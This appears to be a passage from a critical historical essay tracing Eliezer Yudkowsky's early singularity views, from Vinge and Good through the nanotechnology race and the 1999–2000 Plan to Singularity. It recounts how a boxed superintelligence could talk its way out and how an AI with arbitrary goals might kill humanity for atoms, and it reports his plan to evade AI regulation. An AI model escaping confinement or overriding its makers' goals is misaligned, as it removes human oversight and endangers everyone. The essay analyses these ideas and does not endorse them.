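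The novella also describes how good it would feel to be a superintelligence. To defeat the Mailman, two hackers seize much of the world's computing power, and for a while their minds expand to fill it. Vinge describes one hacker's old human self as "an insect wandering in the cathedral his mind had become". They beat the program and then regretfully give up most of what they have gained. A reader could finish the novella afraid of the Mailman or envious of the hackers, and Yudkowsky's conduct in 1996 suggests that he was envious.

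The collection includes an excerpt from *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), which never shows superintelligence directly. People who have spent centuries inside force fields that stop time emerge to find the Earth empty. Some think aliens exterminated humanity, others think everyone became something greater and left, and Vinge never reveals what happened.

In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, which won the 1993 Hugo Award for best novel, Vinge found a way to portray superhuman minds by dividing the galaxy into zones with different natural laws. The Alexandrian's reviewer explains that no thought like ours is possible near the core, that humans live in a Slow Zone where nothing much cleverer than a human can exist, and that faster-than-light ships and advanced AI work only further out. In the outermost zone, the Transcend, the Singularity is possible and civilisations more or less fall into it. The superintelligences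 there are called Powers, a word Yudkowsky had borrowed by 1998. At the start of the novel, human researchers at the edge of the Transcend follow instructions they don't fully understand from an ancient archive, and wake a Power that enslaves or kills almost everyone it reaches. Another Power helps the heroes, and most of the rest take little interest in lesser beings.

The opening of *A Fire Upon the Deep* is much closer to Yudkowsky's later view than any robot revolt is. Clever people cause a disaster by running a program they can't predict, and once it is awake they have no time to correct the mistake. But he knew the novel by September 1998, when he was still in favour of getting to superintelligence quickly. If the novel did make him fear superintelligence, the effect took several years to appear.

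### The warning in Vinge's 1993 essay

Vinge put the danger much more plainly outside his fiction. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, predicts that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that "the human era will be ended" shortly afterwards. Vinge says he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He sees four routes to it: a computer could wake up, a large network could wake up, people could merge with their computers, or biologists could improve the brain. He says the result could be "pretty bad" and names the physical extinction of the human race as one possibility. He thinks extinction may not be the scariest possibility, given how people treat animals.

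Vinge considers three ways of avoiding this and rejects them all. Governments could forbid the research, but any advance in automation gives its owner such an advantage that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first. People could lock the machine up, as Eric Drexler had proposed. Vinge asks his readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. In five minutes of the masters' time, a prisoner could spend a decade composing helpful advice that would also lead to release. People could also build rules into the machine's mind, like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Vinge objects that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable than one without them, so competition would favour the dangerous version.

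None of these objections is decisive. The prisoner argument, for instance, assumes that the machine wants to get out and that its guards will act on what it tells them. But one can dispute these arguments without knowing any fiction. Vinge does mention some: Asimov's laws, the ban on thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune*, and a Greg Bear story in which the great changes take hours. He removed all three references from *Technological Singularity*, a slightly altered version of the essay, without weakening the warning of extinction or the reasons for it.

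It is uncertain how soon Yudkowsky read the essay, though it was easy to find, since NASA had put it on its reports server and *Whole Earth Review* had printed a version in the winter of 1993. In 1996 he took only part of what Vinge had to offer. Vinge thought that nobody could stop the Singularity, but that people were free to choose its "initial conditions" and might be able to make it less hostile to them. He considered improving human minds as a possibly safer path, though he found some of those proposals "a little scary" too. The sentence on page 47 includes none of this. It is about what people will be unable to know, and is as compatible with a very good outcome as with a disastrous one.

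### Good's argument

Vinge credited others with the central idea. He quoted the mathematician Stan Ulam's report of a 1950s conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of technological change approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, though, so he cited a 1965 paper by I. J. Good for the idea of superhuman minds.

Good defines an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including a better version of itself, which could then do the same. Good concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to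 make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first steps of Good's argument follow from his definition, but his claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" result does not. A machine that can design a slightly better machine starts an explosion only if the machines get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find. Much also depends on Good's proviso about control, which he mentions only in a subordinate clause. Vinge complained that Good had described the runaway improvement without pursuing "its most disturbing consequences", since such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

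Good was writing as a statistician, and his argument does not depend on a plot. Vinge, then a teenager, had finished the story "Bookworm, Run!" three years before Good's paper appeared, so the two came separately to the thought that minds above the human level would change everything. Good contributed the feedback, the part that matters most for the argument of Yudkowsky's first essay.

### Four years to infinity

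On 18 November 1996 Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that he had published two web pages, "of interest to all humans on the planet Earth (in my humble opinion)". *Algernon's Law* was about enhancing human brains. Its law is that any simple improvement to the human mind must be a net disadvantage in evolutionary terms, presumably because evolution would otherwise have made it already. The other page was *Staring into the Singularity*, which the announcement, *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), describes as an attempt to drive home "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human" and to explain why discussing life after the Singularity is futile. The essay also contained what he called the Interim Meaning of Life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

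The essay's opening became its best-known part. Papworth (2005) copied it onto her blog in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. Yudkowsky first writes that computing speed doubles every two years, then every two years *of work*, and finally every two *subjective* years of work, meaning two years as the researchers experience them. The three versions are equivalent while the researchers are human. Once the researchers are AIs running on the computers they design, each doubling of speed also halves the time they need for the next. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, and the next three take six months, three months and six weeks.

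These intervals have a finite sum. After *n* doublings the machines are 2ⁿ times as fast as at the start, and the time elapsed in years is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ).

However large *n* becomes, the total never reaches four years. After ten doublings the machines run at 1,024 times their original speed, and the infinitely many remaining doublings would fit into the next day and a half. Ordinary exponential growth stays finite at any given time, but here the speed after *t* years is 4/(4 − *t*) times the original, which has no finite value at *t* = 4. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, had published a similar argument in 1985.

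*Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001) may have reworded this opening, but the argument was there from the start. It explains the last three years of the forecast in his letter about nanotechnology. If the first doubling takes eighteen months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total is 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 and so on, or exactly three years. Yudkowsky writes in the essay that computers will match the brain in 2021, as the letter had implied, and adds, "But personally, I'd like to do it sooner."

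The sum is correct, but it rests on several assumptions that Yudkowsky doesn't defend in the opening. One is that only thinking takes time. If eighteen months of each two-year cycle are spent on design, which faster machines can speed up, and six months on building factories and testing chips, which they can't, then each doubling takes less time than the last, but never less than six months. Another assumption is that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each takes twice as much as the last, the extra work cancels the extra speed, and speed keeps doubling every two years, as it did under human researchers. The table shows how many years a given number of doublings takes in each case.

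| Doublings | Speed, compared with the start | As in the essay | With six months of building each time | With twice the work each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 6 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 20 |
| No limit | Infinite | 4.0 | Never | Never |

In between, the result depends on how quickly the work grows. If each doubling takes *r* times as much work as the one before, the whole series takes 4/(2 − *r*) years as long as *r* is less than 2. With *r* at 1.5, that is eight years instead of four. At 2 or more, there is no singularity. The argument therefore depends on a fact about chip design that arithmetic can't provide. Even with delays from factories, machines that became a thousand times faster in eight years would be alarming, so showing that their speed can't become infinite wouldn't rule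 out the danger.

The infinity is impossible, because computers are made of matter and signals inside them can't travel faster than light. At the time, Yudkowsky believed that "surely the lightspeed limit would be no barrier to superintelligence". He later identified this belief as perhaps the point where his enthusiasm had started to produce false beliefs.

His forecast also depended on software, since a computer as powerful as a brain still needs programs that can do research. By 2021, no machine could take over from human chip designers. In 1993, Vinge had expected the software to involve many false starts, and thought that if engineers failed to automate design, hardware progress might level off and the Singularity might never come. Later advocates have focused on feedback within software, where better programs help to write better programs without waiting for new chips to be made. Forethought's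 *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* is about that version, which avoids some of the delay but still depends on whether each improvement is harder to find than the last.

Finally, Yudkowsky's calculation by itself yields at best a fast human mind, while his thesis that superintelligences would be incomprehensible requires minds that are better as well as faster. Vinge called a mind that merely thinks faster "weakly superhuman", and asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight in a thousand years. A writer on the blog of Princeton's CITP, a centre for technology policy, makes a related objection from chess. Over more than thirty years, the computing power and algorithms behind chess programs improved exponentially, while the programs' ratings rose linearly. That is a useful warning, but the rating scale is logarithmic. Every 100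 points multiply the stronger player's odds by about 1.8, so linear growth in ratings is exponential growth in the odds of winning, and whether intelligence explodes depends partly on the measure chosen.

By September 1998 Yudkowsky thought he had got "large chunks" of the essay wrong. He has since written on his home page that the kind of Singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law", the regular improvement in chips that he had opened the essay with. The 1996 essay combined the three schools of Singularity thought he later distinguished. It used Kurzweil's curve to set the date, Good's feedback to explain the acceleration, and Vinge's horizon to conclude that nobody could know what came next.

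That conclusion fits poorly with the Interim Meaning of Life. If humans can know nothing about what lies beyond the Singularity, they have no grounds for wanting to reach it as fast as possible. Yudkowsky could hold both views only because he made one exception: he was sure that superintelligences would be ethical.

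## Why he first wanted superintelligence built quickly, 1996 to 2000

Yudkowsky's argument that superintelligences would be ethical was also a reason to build one quickly. He reasoned that if life has a meaning, a superintelligence will find it and act on it, and if life has none, nobody loses anything by trying. By 1999 he also argued that only a superintelligence could arrive in time to save humanity from weapons made with molecular nanotechnology. By his own account, he decided what to do with his life within moments of reading Vinge, so he probably worked out both arguments after making the decision they support.

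### A goal that justifies itself

On 3 December 1996, two weeks after Yudkowsky announced *Staring into the Singularity*, members of the Extropians list were arguing under the heading "Singularity-worship". He conceded that his claim "The Powers will be ethical" sounded like worship, and explained his reasoning for it.

Yudkowsky wrote that a mind acts on goals and can ask what justifies each one. A person crosses the room to get a tissue, wants the tissue to stop an itch, and wants the itch to stop because evolution made itching unpleasant. Most such chains end in something that came from evolution or upbringing and that nobody has justified. A mind that questioned all its goals would therefore look for one that justifies itself. He called this goal the Meaning of Life and compared it to the First Cause, the uncaused thing that some philosophers put at the start of every chain of causes.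 He expected this goal to be the same for every observer, as a correct explanation of consciousness would be.

He couldn't work out the Meaning himself, so he adopted an Interim Meaning, which was to find the real one through the Singularity. He thought a Power would reason the same way. Whether it then behaved ethically would depend on whether the Meaning could override the goals its makers had built in, so he opposed building in anything like Asimov's laws of robotics. He concluded that if human lives had objective meaning, the Powers would know it and wouldn't kill us. If human lives had none, he didn't care, "ethically speaking", whether the Powers ground us up for spare atoms.

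This reasoning has gaps. A mind that looks for a self-justifying goal may not find one. A chess program that could examine its goal of winning might find no further reason for it and keep playing. A mind might also find the true theory of morality and remain unmoved by it, because nothing in its design makes it care. Yudkowsky partly recognized this last problem, since his conclusion depended on the Meaning's power to override other goals, but he didn't explain in the message where that power would come from.

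Two months later Yudkowsky wrote that somebody would have to engineer an objective, self-justifying goal, because he could not point to an existing one. Doing so would require solving two problems from philosophy: the First Cause and the "hard problem" of consciousness, the question of why physical processes in a brain come with any experience at all. He uses Vinge's word "Powers", but replacing it with "superintelligences" would not make the argument stronger or weaker.

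### Why the "no meaning" case cancels

Yudkowsky's case for acting before anybody has found the Meaning is an expected-value calculation. This involves multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability, adding up the products for each choice, and picking the choice with the higher total. He gave no figures for the values, so those below are only illustrative.

Let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning. If it has one, say that building a superintelligence is worth 10, because the machine will discover the meaning and act on it, and that waiting is worth 4. If life has no meaning, nothing is worth anything, and both choices score 0. The totals are:

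Build: *p* × 10 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = 10*p*

Wait: *p* × 4 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = 4*p*

At *p* = 0.9 building scores 9 against 3.6, and at *p* = 0.1 it scores 1 against 0.4. Its advantage shrinks as *p* falls but disappears only when *p* is zero. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky accordingly gave a "moderate probability" to life being meaningless but declined to worry about it until the probability reached 100%, because the possibility has no effect on decisions about where to put one's effort.

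The arithmetic is correct. Any case in which all choices come out equal makes no difference to which choice is best. Yudkowsky pointed out in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, criticizing his own earlier argument, that the value doesn't have to be zero. If everything were worth 100 regardless of what anybody did, that case would cancel too. He took this as a sign that his younger self had mistakenly thought of value as a sort of stuff that outcomes contain, rather than as a way of ranking them.

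His mistake was to list too few cases. Life might have a meaning and the AI might pursue something else.

| Case | Build | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Life has a meaning, and the AI finds it and obeys it | 10 | 4 |
| Life has no meaning | 0 | 0 |
| Life has a meaning, but the AI pursues an arbitrary goal | 0 | 4 |

Suppose the chance that life has a meaning is one half, and let *c* be the chance that, if it does, the AI finds the meaning and obeys it. Building is now worth 0.5 × *c* × 10, or 5*c*, and waiting is worth 0.5 × 4, or 2, so building is better only if *c* is above 0.4. If *c* is 0.9, building is worth 4.5, but if *c* is 0.2, it is worth only 1. The no-meaning case still doesn't affect the choice, but the arbitrary-goal case does, because its entries for building and waiting differ. One therefore has to know how likely the AI is to have the wrong goals before deciding whether to build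 it.

The zeros in the no-meaning row are also doubtful. They are correct only if nothing matters to anybody without a morality that binds every possible mind. But parents can want their children to live without believing that such a morality exists. If their wishes count for anything, an AI that kills everyone scores lower than waiting even in a universe without objective morality, so the possibility Yudkowsky thought he could ignore is a reason for caution. He came close to this diagnosis in 2008, when he wrote that he had imagined "should" as a pure essence of compellingness, and had assumed without noticing that human beings use "right" to mean whatever would compel an arbitrary mind.

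### Why he thought arbitrary goals would lose

Yudkowsky had considered the possibility of arbitrary goals by 1998, and he argued against it at some length. In a section of *Singularity Analysis* on the motives of superintelligences, he wrote that an AI would act on interim goals up to some unknown point, and after that it would know some real goal and act on that. He didn't know what the real goal would be, but his best candidate was the experience of pleasure.

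He thought a self-improving AI would lose its arbitrary goals as it repeatedly redesigned itself. At each redesign, everything else the AI knew would support a goal with a good justification, but not one that somebody had simply put there. An arbitrary goal would have to survive every redesign, because once it was dropped, the AI would have no reason to restore it. He put an 85% chance on there being a level of intelligence beyond which justified goals were certain to prevail, at least in any seed AI that humans could design. Even without such a level, he called this outcome "near-certain". His evidence was that unusually intelligent people have a long tradition of replacing the goals evolution gave them with their own, and that he wouldn't hesitate to lose his own arbitrary goals. He mocked people who expected their superintelligent future selves to go on enjoying chocolate.

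On those figures *c* is well above 0.4, and the revised sum still favours building. The argument then depends entirely on his premise that "questions of morality are questions of truth". If wanting chocolate isn't a belief, greater intelligence can't show it to be false. An AI also has to use its present goals to judge whether a redesign is an improvement. If it wanted chocolate, it would foresee that a successor without that desire would obtain less chocolate, so it would have a reason to keep the desire. People who rebel against evolution are only weak evidence against this, because evolution gave them many conflicting desires and they set some aside in favour of others.

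Yudkowsky imagined a sceptic asking why anyone would want to rewrite their own personality. He answered that a mind that knew the exact probability of every statement couldn't feel hope or fear, and that the reluctance to change would disappear along with the old fears. But knowing the exact odds of an outcome doesn't stop someone from preferring it, as a gambler still prefers to win.

The same essay lists reasons why superintelligences might not simply remake our world, many of them illustrated with novels. Near the end of the list, he allowed that such beings might end up with arbitrary goals, "perhaps even goals programmed into them by humans". He rated this "very slightly plausible" and warned that it was incredibly dangerous and that nobody must try it. In 1998, then, he thought it was dangerous to try to choose a superintelligence's goals and safe to let it find its own. That view is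 close to the reverse of the Friendly AI programme he began in 2000.

Yudkowsky wasn't sure that a superintelligence with the right goals would spare anyone. He thought the outcome depended on whether it needed atoms, whether it valued humans and, if it valued them, whether it would upgrade them by force. If it needed atoms and didn't value people, everyone would die. If it needed atoms and valued people, they would become superintelligences or stay human, whichever was more efficient. If it valued people and was willing to force them, it would turn them all into superintelligences. If it valued them but wasn't willing to force them, it would let them live on in a simulated world until they grew up. If it neither needed atoms nor valued people, it would probably give them whatever computing capacity they wanted, or at worst leave them alone.

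Yudkowsky saw "excellent arguments" on both sides of all three questions, which changed from month to month, and said he had no idea what the answers were and didn't need to know. By 1998, while still arguing for haste, he had written that an AI that was indifferent to people and had a use for matter could kill everybody without hating them or wanting to rule. Stories about robots that resent their makers don't contain this idea.

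### Accepting that everybody might die

By September 1998 Yudkowsky had decided to go ahead with superintelligence even if it killed everyone. In the message describing how he found Vinge's book, he recalled having been sure that the Powers would be ethical and that he would therefore survive and become one. He was still sure they would be ethical, but now thought that even ethical beings might take humans apart for their atoms, since "simple efficiency may require it". He was willing to accept a painful death for himself, the people he loved and the entire human race.

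He added that his commitment to the Singularity was "fairly unaffected" by these probabilities varying between 0% and 90%. He presented this as freeing him to evaluate arguments for and against the dark possibilities calmly, without distorting his philosophy to avoid them, since no answer would change what he did. That is true, but it also removed his main reason for evaluating them with care, because he had nothing to gain from learning whether the right figure was 5% or 85%.

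He also gave reasons that didn't depend on the sum. He wrote that every earlier generation had died, that humanity would certainly die out within a billion years, and that it wouldn't be so horrible to die giving birth to something greater. Some generation would eventually face the choice between Singularity and extinction, and he saw no reason to put it off. He was moving from the fact that everybody dies to the conclusion that it hardly matters when, and the same reasoning would leave nobody with grounds to object to a nuclear war.

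Yudkowsky (1999) expressed a similar idea more calmly in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, writing that humanity's role in the cosmos is "to become or create our successors". Below this he quoted Vinge's 1993 forecast of the end of the human era, so he had encountered at least the central claim of Vinge's essay by 2000, when he last updated the page. Vinge had attached a warning to the forecast, but Yudkowsky used it to support an optimistic account of what people are for.

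Yudkowsky's 2008 confession, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, is fairly accurate about all this, considering that he refused to reread his old writings. It includes the cancellation argument, the links he drew between morality, consciousness and the existence of the universe, and his hope that pleasure might be intrinsically good. He even condemns his habit of excusing vague reasoning by calling it a "best guess", the phrase he had used in September 1998 to describe his commitment.

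The memoir differs from what he wrote at the time in two respects. It omits the possibility that an AI might simply fail to do what is right, so a reader would suppose this had never occurred to him. In his 1998 messages he named that possibility, put numbers on the alternatives and dismissed it. He also says in the memoir that he saw "no reason" why wiping out humanity should turn out to be right, but in 1998 he had suggested efficiency as a reason and said he could live with it.

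### The debate over goo

Someone who accepted every objection so far might still favour speed if waiting was dangerous. Suppose an AI built today has an 85% chance of turning out well, and ten more years of work would raise this to 95%. Waiting is better unless there is more than about a one in ten chance that something else destroys humanity in those ten years. In the late 1990s Yudkowsky came to think that nanotechnology made that chance far higher than one in ten.

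In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky recalls that by the end of a debate in "1997 or 1998" he had noticed for the first time that the survival of intelligent life from Earth was at risk. His fellow technophiles were debating whether attack would be easier than defence once people had molecular machines. Some spoke of unassailable walls of diamond. He answered that diamond doesn't stop a nuclear weapon and that attack had been beating defence since 1945.

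The messages from the debate survive, and the main exchange took place in August and September 1997. Nick Bostrom started it on 18 August with *Hanson antiproliferation method?* (Bostrom 1997), in which he asked the list how to deal with the spread of weapons of mass destruction. He thought nanotechnology might become able to "eliminate all intelligent life on earth" before anybody had settled in space. He suggested world government as one solution and invited better ones. He also rejected the view, which he had heard people defend, that everybody has a right to their own nuclear bomb, because one bomb could kill more than a million people and probably more than one person in a million would use it.

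By 24 August Yudkowsky was arguing that humanity could survive a nuclear war but not "molecular warfare". He complained that many people on the list lacked "a deep-seated faith in the innate perversity of the universe". He argued that if everybody had nanotechnology, they would in effect all have launch buttons for the world's nuclear weapons, so a single group or very few groups would have to control it.

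Anders Sandberg, a member with a background in neuroscience, was the main advocate of defence. He imagined survivors sealing themselves in bunkers and designing machines that would prey on the attackers. Bostrom called this wishful thinking and wondered whether Sandberg had been reading too much science fiction, and Yudkowsky agreed. A few days later Sandberg complained to Yudkowsky about "unrealistic Hollywood speculations". Each side thus suspected that fiction had misled the other, making Sandberg too hopeful and his opponents too fearful.

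Yudkowsky's main premise was that destroying things is easier than creating them. He wrote that people keep catching colds even though the human immune system is far more sophisticated than a virus. He argued that viruses fail to kill everybody only because a virus does worse when it kills its host, and that a designed weapon would not have this limit. Sandberg asked for hard calculations. He warned that people overestimate the risk of huge disasters and that fear makes them turn to authoritarian solutions. Yudkowsky answered that nanomachines could presumably build nuclear weapons and so must be at least as destructive as those weapons. He then told Sandberg that he would "just have to take my word on this one". Sandberg also asked whether it was realistic to judge defences against machines intelligent enough to hunt down the last survivors. By that standard, he suggested, we should also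 prepare for an Ebola virus that mutates quickly, seeks out heat and spreads like the common cold.

In the exchange about diamond, on 28 August, Sandberg proposed dividing a city, or an enhanced human body, into compartments with diamond walls, so that defenders could seal off any section attackers had entered. Yudkowsky replied that "There are no invulnerable shells". He said the attackers would blow off a layer with explosives, eat the debris and repeat until the city was the size of an apple core. He distinguished grey goo, a swarm that gets loose by accident, from "black goo", a swarm designed as a weapon, and thought people worried too much about grey goo.

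His argument here was better than his appeal to his own word. He granted that a city with several layers of defence might survive a nuclear attack, and that the two sides might be evenly matched in close fighting. But he argued that the attackers would have a strategic advantage, because they would surround the city and could draw on the planet's mass, while the city would have limited material and fragile people to protect. He admitted that his picture of the battle came partly from Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical game in which one stray cell can wreck a large pattern, and that real molecules are much sturdier.

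Yudkowsky thought three or four powers with nanotechnology might be about as stable as the existing nuclear powers, depending on how likely a first strike was to succeed. With a hundred or more, he wrote, "We'd be doomed." In a message on 3 September he argued that defences wouldn't solve the problem. Rival governments would see any attempt to build a nanotechnological immune system as an attempt to win the arms race, as they had seen missile defence, and might attack before it was ready.

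The same day, Yudkowsky (1997) listed in *NANO* what he had learned. He wrote that a surrounded "island" loses to the "sea" around it, whichever one attacks, and that a world with five or more governments with nanotechnology would be unstable. He recommended that research continue and that the first group to succeed disable nearly all nuclear weapons. He thought this group should also prepare evacuation capsules and crude immune systems before telling anyone, with help from Bill Gates or the US government if necessary.

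Yudkowsky therefore accurately remembered the debate's subject, its approximate date and even the diamond, but he was less accurate about how he came to see the danger. He remembered noticing it in the heat of argument. Bostrom had stated it in the opening message, however, and Yudkowsky was asserting it only six days later, so he may have discovered it less independently than he thought.

He also wrote in *Raised in Technophilia* that he responded by deciding to go "full steam ahead on AI, so as to develop it before nanotechnology". He did not mention AI in his recommendations of September 1997. He may have thought of the race between the two technologies soon afterwards, but he spelled it out on the list in January 1999. This new reason for his old plan may therefore have taken more than a year to develop, rather than coming to him in one realisation as he remembered.

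### A race against nanotechnology

On 5 January 1999, when he was nineteen, Yudkowsky wrote that "Humanity's primary hope of survival lies in a quick kill via AI", by which he meant a decisive early success. Drexler had hoped that swarms of defensive machines called active shields could protect the planet, but Yudkowsky called them "a pipe dream". He argued that nanotechnology would be more destructive than nuclear weapons. A country could develop it with less warning to others, would have a better chance of winning with a first strike, and would gain more by using it. So he thought the threat of retaliation wouldn't keep the peace, and a nuclear power that felt threatened might strike before its rival was ready.

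Billy Brown, another member of the list, thought a nuclear war would set industry back by only a few decades and that the Singularity would then arrive anyway. Yudkowsky doubted that humanity would have better odds on the second attempt. He then asked everyone "not to deliberately start a nuclear war", whatever their views on the Singularity.

Brown and Yudkowsky went on to argue about weapons the size of moons. Brown told Yudkowsky that when both sides have the same technology, there is no obvious way to tell whether attackers or defenders will win. He also argued that nobody can hide an economy in the outer solar system, because its waste heat would be visible from far away. Yudkowsky maintained that nanotechnology would give attackers an even greater advantage in war than nuclear weapons had. Neither could settle the question, because nobody knew how to build the machines they were describing.

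Yudkowsky thought an arms race in AI would be less dangerous than one in nanotechnology, because no side would own the result. If one side in a war built a superintelligence, he wrote in June 1999, "the war is won by the AI, period", since intelligence "has its own goals". This argument depended on his belief in objective morality, because an AI with its own goals would be a rescue only if those goals were good. Without that belief, he would have been proposing to escape one uncontrollable technology by releasing another.

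### The Plan to Singularity

Yudkowsky set out a strategy for the race in *The Plan to Singularity*, which he wrote in 1999 and 2000. He defined success as the existence of at least one smarter-than-human being with enough power to prevent a catastrophe, and failure as anything that wiped out intelligent life in the solar system. He wrote that billions of deaths would "probably count as at least a partial failure".

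He set a deadline of 2010 for building a seed AI, and preferred 2005. He chose these dates by estimating when each technology would arrive if nobody intervened. He expected AI in 2020 and the uploading of human minds in 2040, but gave nanotechnology an even chance of arriving by 2010. AI would therefore come about ten years too late, and he thought people could speed it up by that much because software is easy to invest in. Uploading would come thirty years too late, so he ruled it out.

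Yudkowsky planned to build AI in stages that would pay for one another. Volunteers would write a new programming language called Flare and a set of AI tools called Aicore, and release both as open source. Companies would adopt the tools because they made software cheaper to write, and an industry would grow around them, as one had around Linux. The tools would be good at working on computer programs, so they would eventually be able to improve their own code. The Singularity Institute would pay for the final stage, in which its programmers would run the "Last Program" on rented supercomputers. He estimated that about $100,000 would be enough to start and that $300,000 would be needed to be sure of lasting three years.

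An appendix gives his method for choosing between futures, which is again to compare expected values. In his example, one action leads to a 30% chance of nanotechnological war and a 50% chance of the Singularity, and another leads to 20% and 45%. He doesn't say which is better, and the answer depends on the value of the futures that contain neither. If the Singularity is worth 1, nanowar 0 and every other future *x*, then the first action is worth 0.5 + 0.2*x* and the second 0.45 + 0.35*x*, so the second is better only if *x* is more than one third. But Yudkowsky expected the world to end in nanowar if nobody intervened. For him *x* was therefore close to zero, and the first action would be better even though it made nanowar more likely.

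Probabilities matter in this appendix, although in September 1998 he had said that they hardly affected his commitment. He still didn't use them to ask what kind of superintelligence people should want. He considered whether minds that began as human might be nicer than minds that began as programs, and doubted it. Even if they were nicer, he argued, nobody should try to hold AI back, because infighting would delay every kind of Singularity and make nanowar more likely. "I don't think we can afford to be picky, at all", he wrote. With the deadline so close, he saw an AI that would be good to people as desirable but not essential.

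The same urgency led him to treat regulation as an obstacle. He wanted supporters to oppose any attempt to regulate AI and to evade the rules if they were adopted. He wanted them to keep copies of their work in several countries and be ready to move the project to Australia or, if necessary, China. If governments banned AI research completely, he wanted the programmers to be able to work in secret, submitting encrypted code under hidden identities. He hoped that supercomputer companies would either believe in the project or "turn a blind eye". He repeated his father's saying about cars and the saddle industry, which supports his later account of why he disliked regulators. He also mentioned having lived with the prospect of nanotechnology "since age eleven", which matches his recollection in *My Childhood Death Spiral*.

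In 2000 Yudkowsky wrote that many people would react badly because they had learned their reflexes from *Star Trek*. If they brought up the Borg, the programme's race of half-mechanical conquerors, one could reply that it was unwise to decide the fate of humanity on the basis of fifty years of bad television. Critics now use the same weak argument against him when they attribute his concern about AI to fiction.

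He also planned for nanotechnology arriving before superintelligence. In that case, preserving the species, probably in a space station, would take priority over saving the six billion people then alive. Programmers should design an AI in advance that could make up for its stupidity with the speed of molecular computers. In March 2000 Yudkowsky (2000) wished somebody luck in preventing a nanowar but called the task hopeless in the long run. He asked for the war to be delayed until at least a couple of years after the invention of such computers, and for machines capable of at least 10^17 operations a second, his estimate for one human brain. With 10^24 he could breed a population of AIs and let them evolve, though he didn't mention what goals the evolved AIs might have. He wanted the machines to go to Moravec, the AI researchers Douglas Hofstadter and Douglas Lenat, and himself, free of regulation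 if possible.

Critics have since held these forecasts against him. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* reports that he predicted nanotechnology would suddenly emerge and kill everyone by 2010. His claim in *The Plan to Singularity* was somewhat weaker. He gave the technology an even chance of arriving by 2010 if nobody intervened, and saw a "significant probability" of extinction in the war that would follow. But this was badly wrong too. Nobody had built a general assembler by 2010, and he had wanted to rush superintelligence to beat a deadline that didn't exist. Because his fear of nanotechnology was a reason to hurry AI, it can't simply have been an early form of his later fear of AI. It does show that he could be confident of a catastrophe, and of its date, by reasoning about machines that nobody had built.

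Yudkowsky kept the race argument after he stopped trusting that any superintelligence would be moral. Early in 2001 he still called AI "much less risky than nanotechnology", but he now calculated the chance of human survival by multiplying three probabilities: that AI comes before nanotechnology, that a Friendly AI is possible, and that the first group to build an AI makes it Friendly. With 60%, 90% and 50%, for example, the result is 27%. If haste raised the chance that AI comes first to 80% but also made the builders careless, cutting their chance of making it Friendly to 35%, the chance of survival would fall to about 25%.

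## How the AI's goals became a design problem, 2000 to 2001

In 1998 Yudkowsky would have seen no point in estimating whether programmers could make an AI Friendly, because he believed that a superintelligence would obey objective morality whatever goals they gave it. During 2000 he came to treat that belief as only a possibility, so he had to ask what an AI would do if no such morality existed. In March he mentioned this case as a precaution in arguments on the Extropians list. By November, after months of questions from other members, he was spending much of his time on it.

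### Instructions for a mind with nothing better to do

Yudkowsky's most persistent opponent, who signed himself D. den Otter, wanted above all to survive. He proposed that a group of people copy their minds into computers and become the first superintelligences. He had put the chance that AIs would wipe out humanity at 50%, for lack of data, and Yudkowsky had replied, "That's good enough for me!" In January 2000 den Otter answered a list of Yudkowsky's reasons for optimism. One was that there might be no objective morality and that Powers might be "freely programmable".

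On 12 March, in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky (2000) explained what he would do with a programmable Power. He wrote that if something pushes every sufficiently advanced mind towards the same ultimate goal, nobody can do anything about it, and it will affect uploaded humans just as it affects AIs. If nothing does, programmers can give a mind "momentum", meaning instructions that it carries out "for lack of anything better to do". He called such a mind a Sysop, short for system operator. It would run the solar system roughly as an operating system runs a computer. Anyone, including den Otter, could upload themselves and do almost anything they liked, but the Sysop would stop them from harming others. To do that, it would have to stay more intelligent than any of them. Yudkowsky thought a seed AI with these instructions was a realistic possibility before 2015.

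Yudkowsky argued that even a selfish person should prefer this plan. Only one mind can be the first superintelligence, so a member of a group of a thousand has at most a 0.1% chance of being it, whereas he put the chance of surviving with an AI at 30%. Den Otter asked where these figures came from. Yudkowsky replied that the 0.1% followed from symmetry and that he had pulled the 30% "out of thin air". Den Otter pointed out that the true chance of surviving with an AI might then be lower than 0.1%.

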